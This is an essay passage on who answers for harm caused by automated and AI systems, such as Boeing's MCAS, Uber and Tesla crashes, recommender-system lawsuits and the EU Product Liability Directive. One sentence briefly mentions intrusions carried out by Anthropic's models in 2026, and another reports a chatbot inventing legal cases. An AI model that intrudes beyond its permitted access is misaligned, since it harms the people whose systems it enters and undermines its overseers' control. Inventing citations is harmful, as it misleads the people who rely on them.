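| **Public accountability:** officials who can answer to citizens | A contractor can't or won't explain errors in a state's welfare software | Keep officials able and willing to answer for software they buy |
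| **Active responsibility:** people who try to prevent harm beforehand | A manager sees only the benefits of a product and thinks its harms are not her concern | Give staff the knowledge, motivation and opportunity to prevent harm |

A tool that explains a neural network's outputs might help a doctor, but it wouldn't change a manager's attitude. Compensation helps victims, but a company that can easily afford it may carry on as before.

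Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a test they call *tracing*. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use should know what the system can and can't do, and understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for that action. Boeing would have had trouble passing this test. The chief project engineer of the 737 MAX approved MCAS, ordinary software that did not use machine learning, without knowing that it relied on a single sensor.

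### Many hands

When a large organisation causes harm, many people have each contributed a little, and perhaps none of them did enough to deserve the blame. Political scientists called this *the problem of many hands* decades before neural networks became a concern. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1994, writing that anyone looking for the person who should answer for an injury finds "an intricate web of causes and decisions" (quoted in Goetze).

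The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. The software contained errors, and the manufacturer had removed the physical safeguards that made similar errors harmless in earlier models. The error messages were cryptic and so frequent that operators had learned to dismiss them. The programmer, the managers, the hospitals and the regulators could each blame somebody else.

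Nissenbaum wanted a stricter standard of care for software, and strict liability for defective programs sold to the public, which would make the seller pay without proof of fault. Learning systems involve more contributors, such as the people who supply the data and the firms that adapt a model for their own customers, but the remedy is much the same. If the law names in advance the company that must answer to the victim, the other contributors can argue later about who owes what.

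### The nearest person takes the blame

The public is sometimes quick to blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation by letting blame fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened.

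The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 is one of Elish's main cases. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain from the reactor. The control room had no instrument that directly showed how much water was left, and the indirect readings were wrong. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read, "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". But the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the full explanation.

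In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

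The driver was at fault, because watching the road was her job. But the American accident investigators also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Uber was in a better position than its driver to fix that problem.

### When users deserve blame

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* deals mainly with military commanders and advises them, other things being equal, not to deploy an opaque system. Commanders who lack a minimal understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it might make ought not to use it at all, and those who understand it a little should restrict where and for how long it operates. Using an unpredictable system may be negligent if the user can foresee that it is likely to lead to danger.

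The paper treats judgement as a resource that runs out, and makes an exception that lets a commander hand some tasks to an opaque system if she would otherwise become too tired or overloaded to decide well. This is realistic, but it requires her to assess her own exhaustion accurately when her judgement is worst. The paper also offers a better safeguard: superiors should take the decision away from anyone unfit to make it, which moves some of the responsibility up to them.

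All this assumes the user has a choice. A commander can leave a drone on the ground, but the Lion Air pilots could not decline to use MCAS, because Boeing had built it into the aircraft and left it out of the manual. A passenger has even less choice. It seems fair to blame users only if they had reason to expect trouble and a realistic way to avoid it.

Lawyers who submit court papers written by a chatbot meet both conditions. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and then continued to defend them. The lawyers could have avoided this by looking the cases up, which required no knowledge of neural networks.

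### Who has answered for aircraft

Aviation separates finding out what happened from deciding who is to blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, and any legal proceedings should be separate. In the United States, lawyers can't use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages. The idea is that pilots and engineers will speak more openly to investigators who aren't preparing a case against them.

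An explanation of the harm tends to come long before a verdict. In July 2014 an airliner flying from Ouagadougou to Algiers crashed in Mali, killing all 116 people on board. French investigators reported in 2016 that ice had probably blocked sensors in the engines, so that the autothrottle wrongly reduced power, and that the crew did not react in time. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported that a Paris court convicted Swiftair, the Spanish airline that owned the aircraft, of involuntary manslaughter in September 2026. The fine of €225,000, less than €2,000 for each death, was the maximum, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026).

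Boeing has paid billions of dollars over the 737 MAX, but no individual has gone to prison. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual, was the only person to face a criminal trial, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the government and Boeing reached a new $1.1 billion agreement that avoided a conviction. The judge dismissed the charge that November at the government's request, although he doubted that the deal served the public interest. Some of the crash victims' families appealed.

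The civil cases were simpler because Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of the people who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The courts only had to decide how much each family should get. Boeing has settled most of these claims. In November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger.

In the Boeing case, investigators established in detail how MCAS had caused the crashes, but it was still very hard to convict anyone. The criminal charge concerned what Boeing had told the FAA, not the design of MCAS. Even a complete explanation of a system doesn't show what each person knew or intended, so opacity isn't the only obstacle to assigning blame.

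### Who has answered for recommender systems

American courts have long used Section 230, a 1996 law, to protect social media companies from being treated as the publishers of what their users post. In February 2025 a federal appeals court applied it to a claim that Facebook's recommendations had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The judges held that deciding which posts to show to whom is part of publishing. A New York appeals court ruled similarly that July in lawsuits over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. In 2024, however, another federal appeals court had treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

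Other plaintiffs have avoided the problem by suing over the platforms' design instead of the posts. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her lawyers attacked features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. The jury awarded $6 million, of which Meta was to pay 70%. The same week, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and imposed penalties of $375 million. The companies said they would appeal.

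The evidence before the Los Angeles jury concerned what the companies had built and what they knew about its effects on children, and much of it came from their own documents. The jury did not have to find out why any particular video appeared in the woman's feed. A company can answer for its own design choices, such as endless scrolling, even if none of its engineers can explain the model predictions behind any recommendation.

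### Who has answered for neural networks

When their systems cause harm, AI companies have also had to answer mainly for their own conduct. In October 2023, a Cruise self-driving taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000 for leaving the dragging out of its reports to the federal safety regulator. The authorities could punish that omission without understanding the car's neural networks.

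In August 2025 a Miami jury found a driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third responsible for a young woman's death. The driver had switched on Tesla's Autopilot and was reaching for his dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and killed her. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Elish might see this as progress, because the jury held the company responsible as well as the driver.

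Some companies have settled and changed their products. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, was sued by families of teenagers who had harmed or killed themselves. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that one mother could sue over the app as a defective product. The company stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s that November, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. A settlement compensates the families but does not establish whether the chatbot caused a death.

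In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay a far larger sum, $1.5 billion, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Opacity played no part in this case, because the downloading could be established without looking inside a model.

Disclosure rules mostly require companies to report facts they already have. Since January 2026, California has required the developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer can comply without explaining why its model acted as it did. Similarly, after its models' intrusions in 2026, Anthropic could name a training decision it regretted without finding a single root cause.

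### How the law manages without an explanation

Courts had ways to deal with unexplained harm long before computers. In 1863 an English court heard from a man who had been hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window, but who couldn't say how it had happened. The judges held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless, so the warehouse owner had to show that there had been no carelessness.

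Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, the family of a passenger killed in an accident on board an international flight can claim compensation without anyone first explaining the crash. The airline must pay up to about $200,000 in proven losses even if it did nothing wrong. Above that limit, it can avoid liability only by proving that it wasn't negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame.

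Sometimes a court needs to know only whose system caused the harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, without ever learning how the software worked. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This law rejects Matthias's conclusion, but defendants can still use part of his argument by claiming that the harm was unforeseeable.

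The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is the most thorough attempt to deal with opacity. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider how the product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety.

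Suppose a patient collapses after taking an insulin dose recommended by an app that uses a neural network. Under Article 9 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand.

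Under Article 10, the court must presume that the app was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If she has established a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

The provision that matters most for neural networks applies when the company has disclosed everything and she still can't prove her case. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or the causal link, once she shows that it is likely. The directive's preamble adds that she needn't explain which characteristics of the AI system make the proof difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but the product's opacity is now a problem for the company, because if it can't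 explain why the app recommended that dose, it will struggle to show that the app wasn't defective or didn't cause the harm.

Opacity might strengthen one of the company's defences. The company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. A developer might say this of almost any hidden fault in a neural network. But the test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Better interpretability tools would therefore narrow the defence for every company. Countries may also remove the defence for some products.

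The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it doesn't help someone whom a neural network wrongly refused a loan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with such claims by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with such claims must rely on national law and other rules, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

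### Whether liability changes what builders do

Liability should make builders more careful, but only if victims can win their cases. Suppose a developer expects its product to cause ten injuries a year, each costing €200,000, and could prevent half of them with €500,000 of extra testing. If every victim receives full compensation, the testing saves the developer €1 million in payouts, twice what it costs. If only a quarter of victims can prove their case, it saves €250,000, and the developer is better off skipping the tests and compensating the few who win. Opacity lowers the share of victims who win, and the directive's presumptions should raise it.

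The evidence on whether holding builders liable works in practice is mixed. A 1994 American law ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. In a 2012 paper, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less common after aircraft passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care when they could no longer sue the maker. Those aircraft had already been built, so the study can't show whether liability had led manufacturers to design them better. It does suggest that holding builders liable can make users less careful.

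Researchers could test the new directive's effect on builders by comparing software that can injure people, such as apps that recommend doses of medicine, with software that can only cost them money, such as investment apps. The directive covers the first group and largely leaves out the second. If liability changes conduct, companies in the first group should test for longer, limit risky uses and fix faults sooner, and injuries per million uses should fall. Researchers would also need the same data from before December 2026, and would have to allow for other new rules, such as those on medical devices.

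They should also check what else the companies change. Longer warnings and more documentation might help a company in court without making anyone safer, and a company might withdraw a useful product for fear of being sued. The best evidence would be internal records showing that a company had delayed a release or redesigned a product because it expected to pay for the harm.
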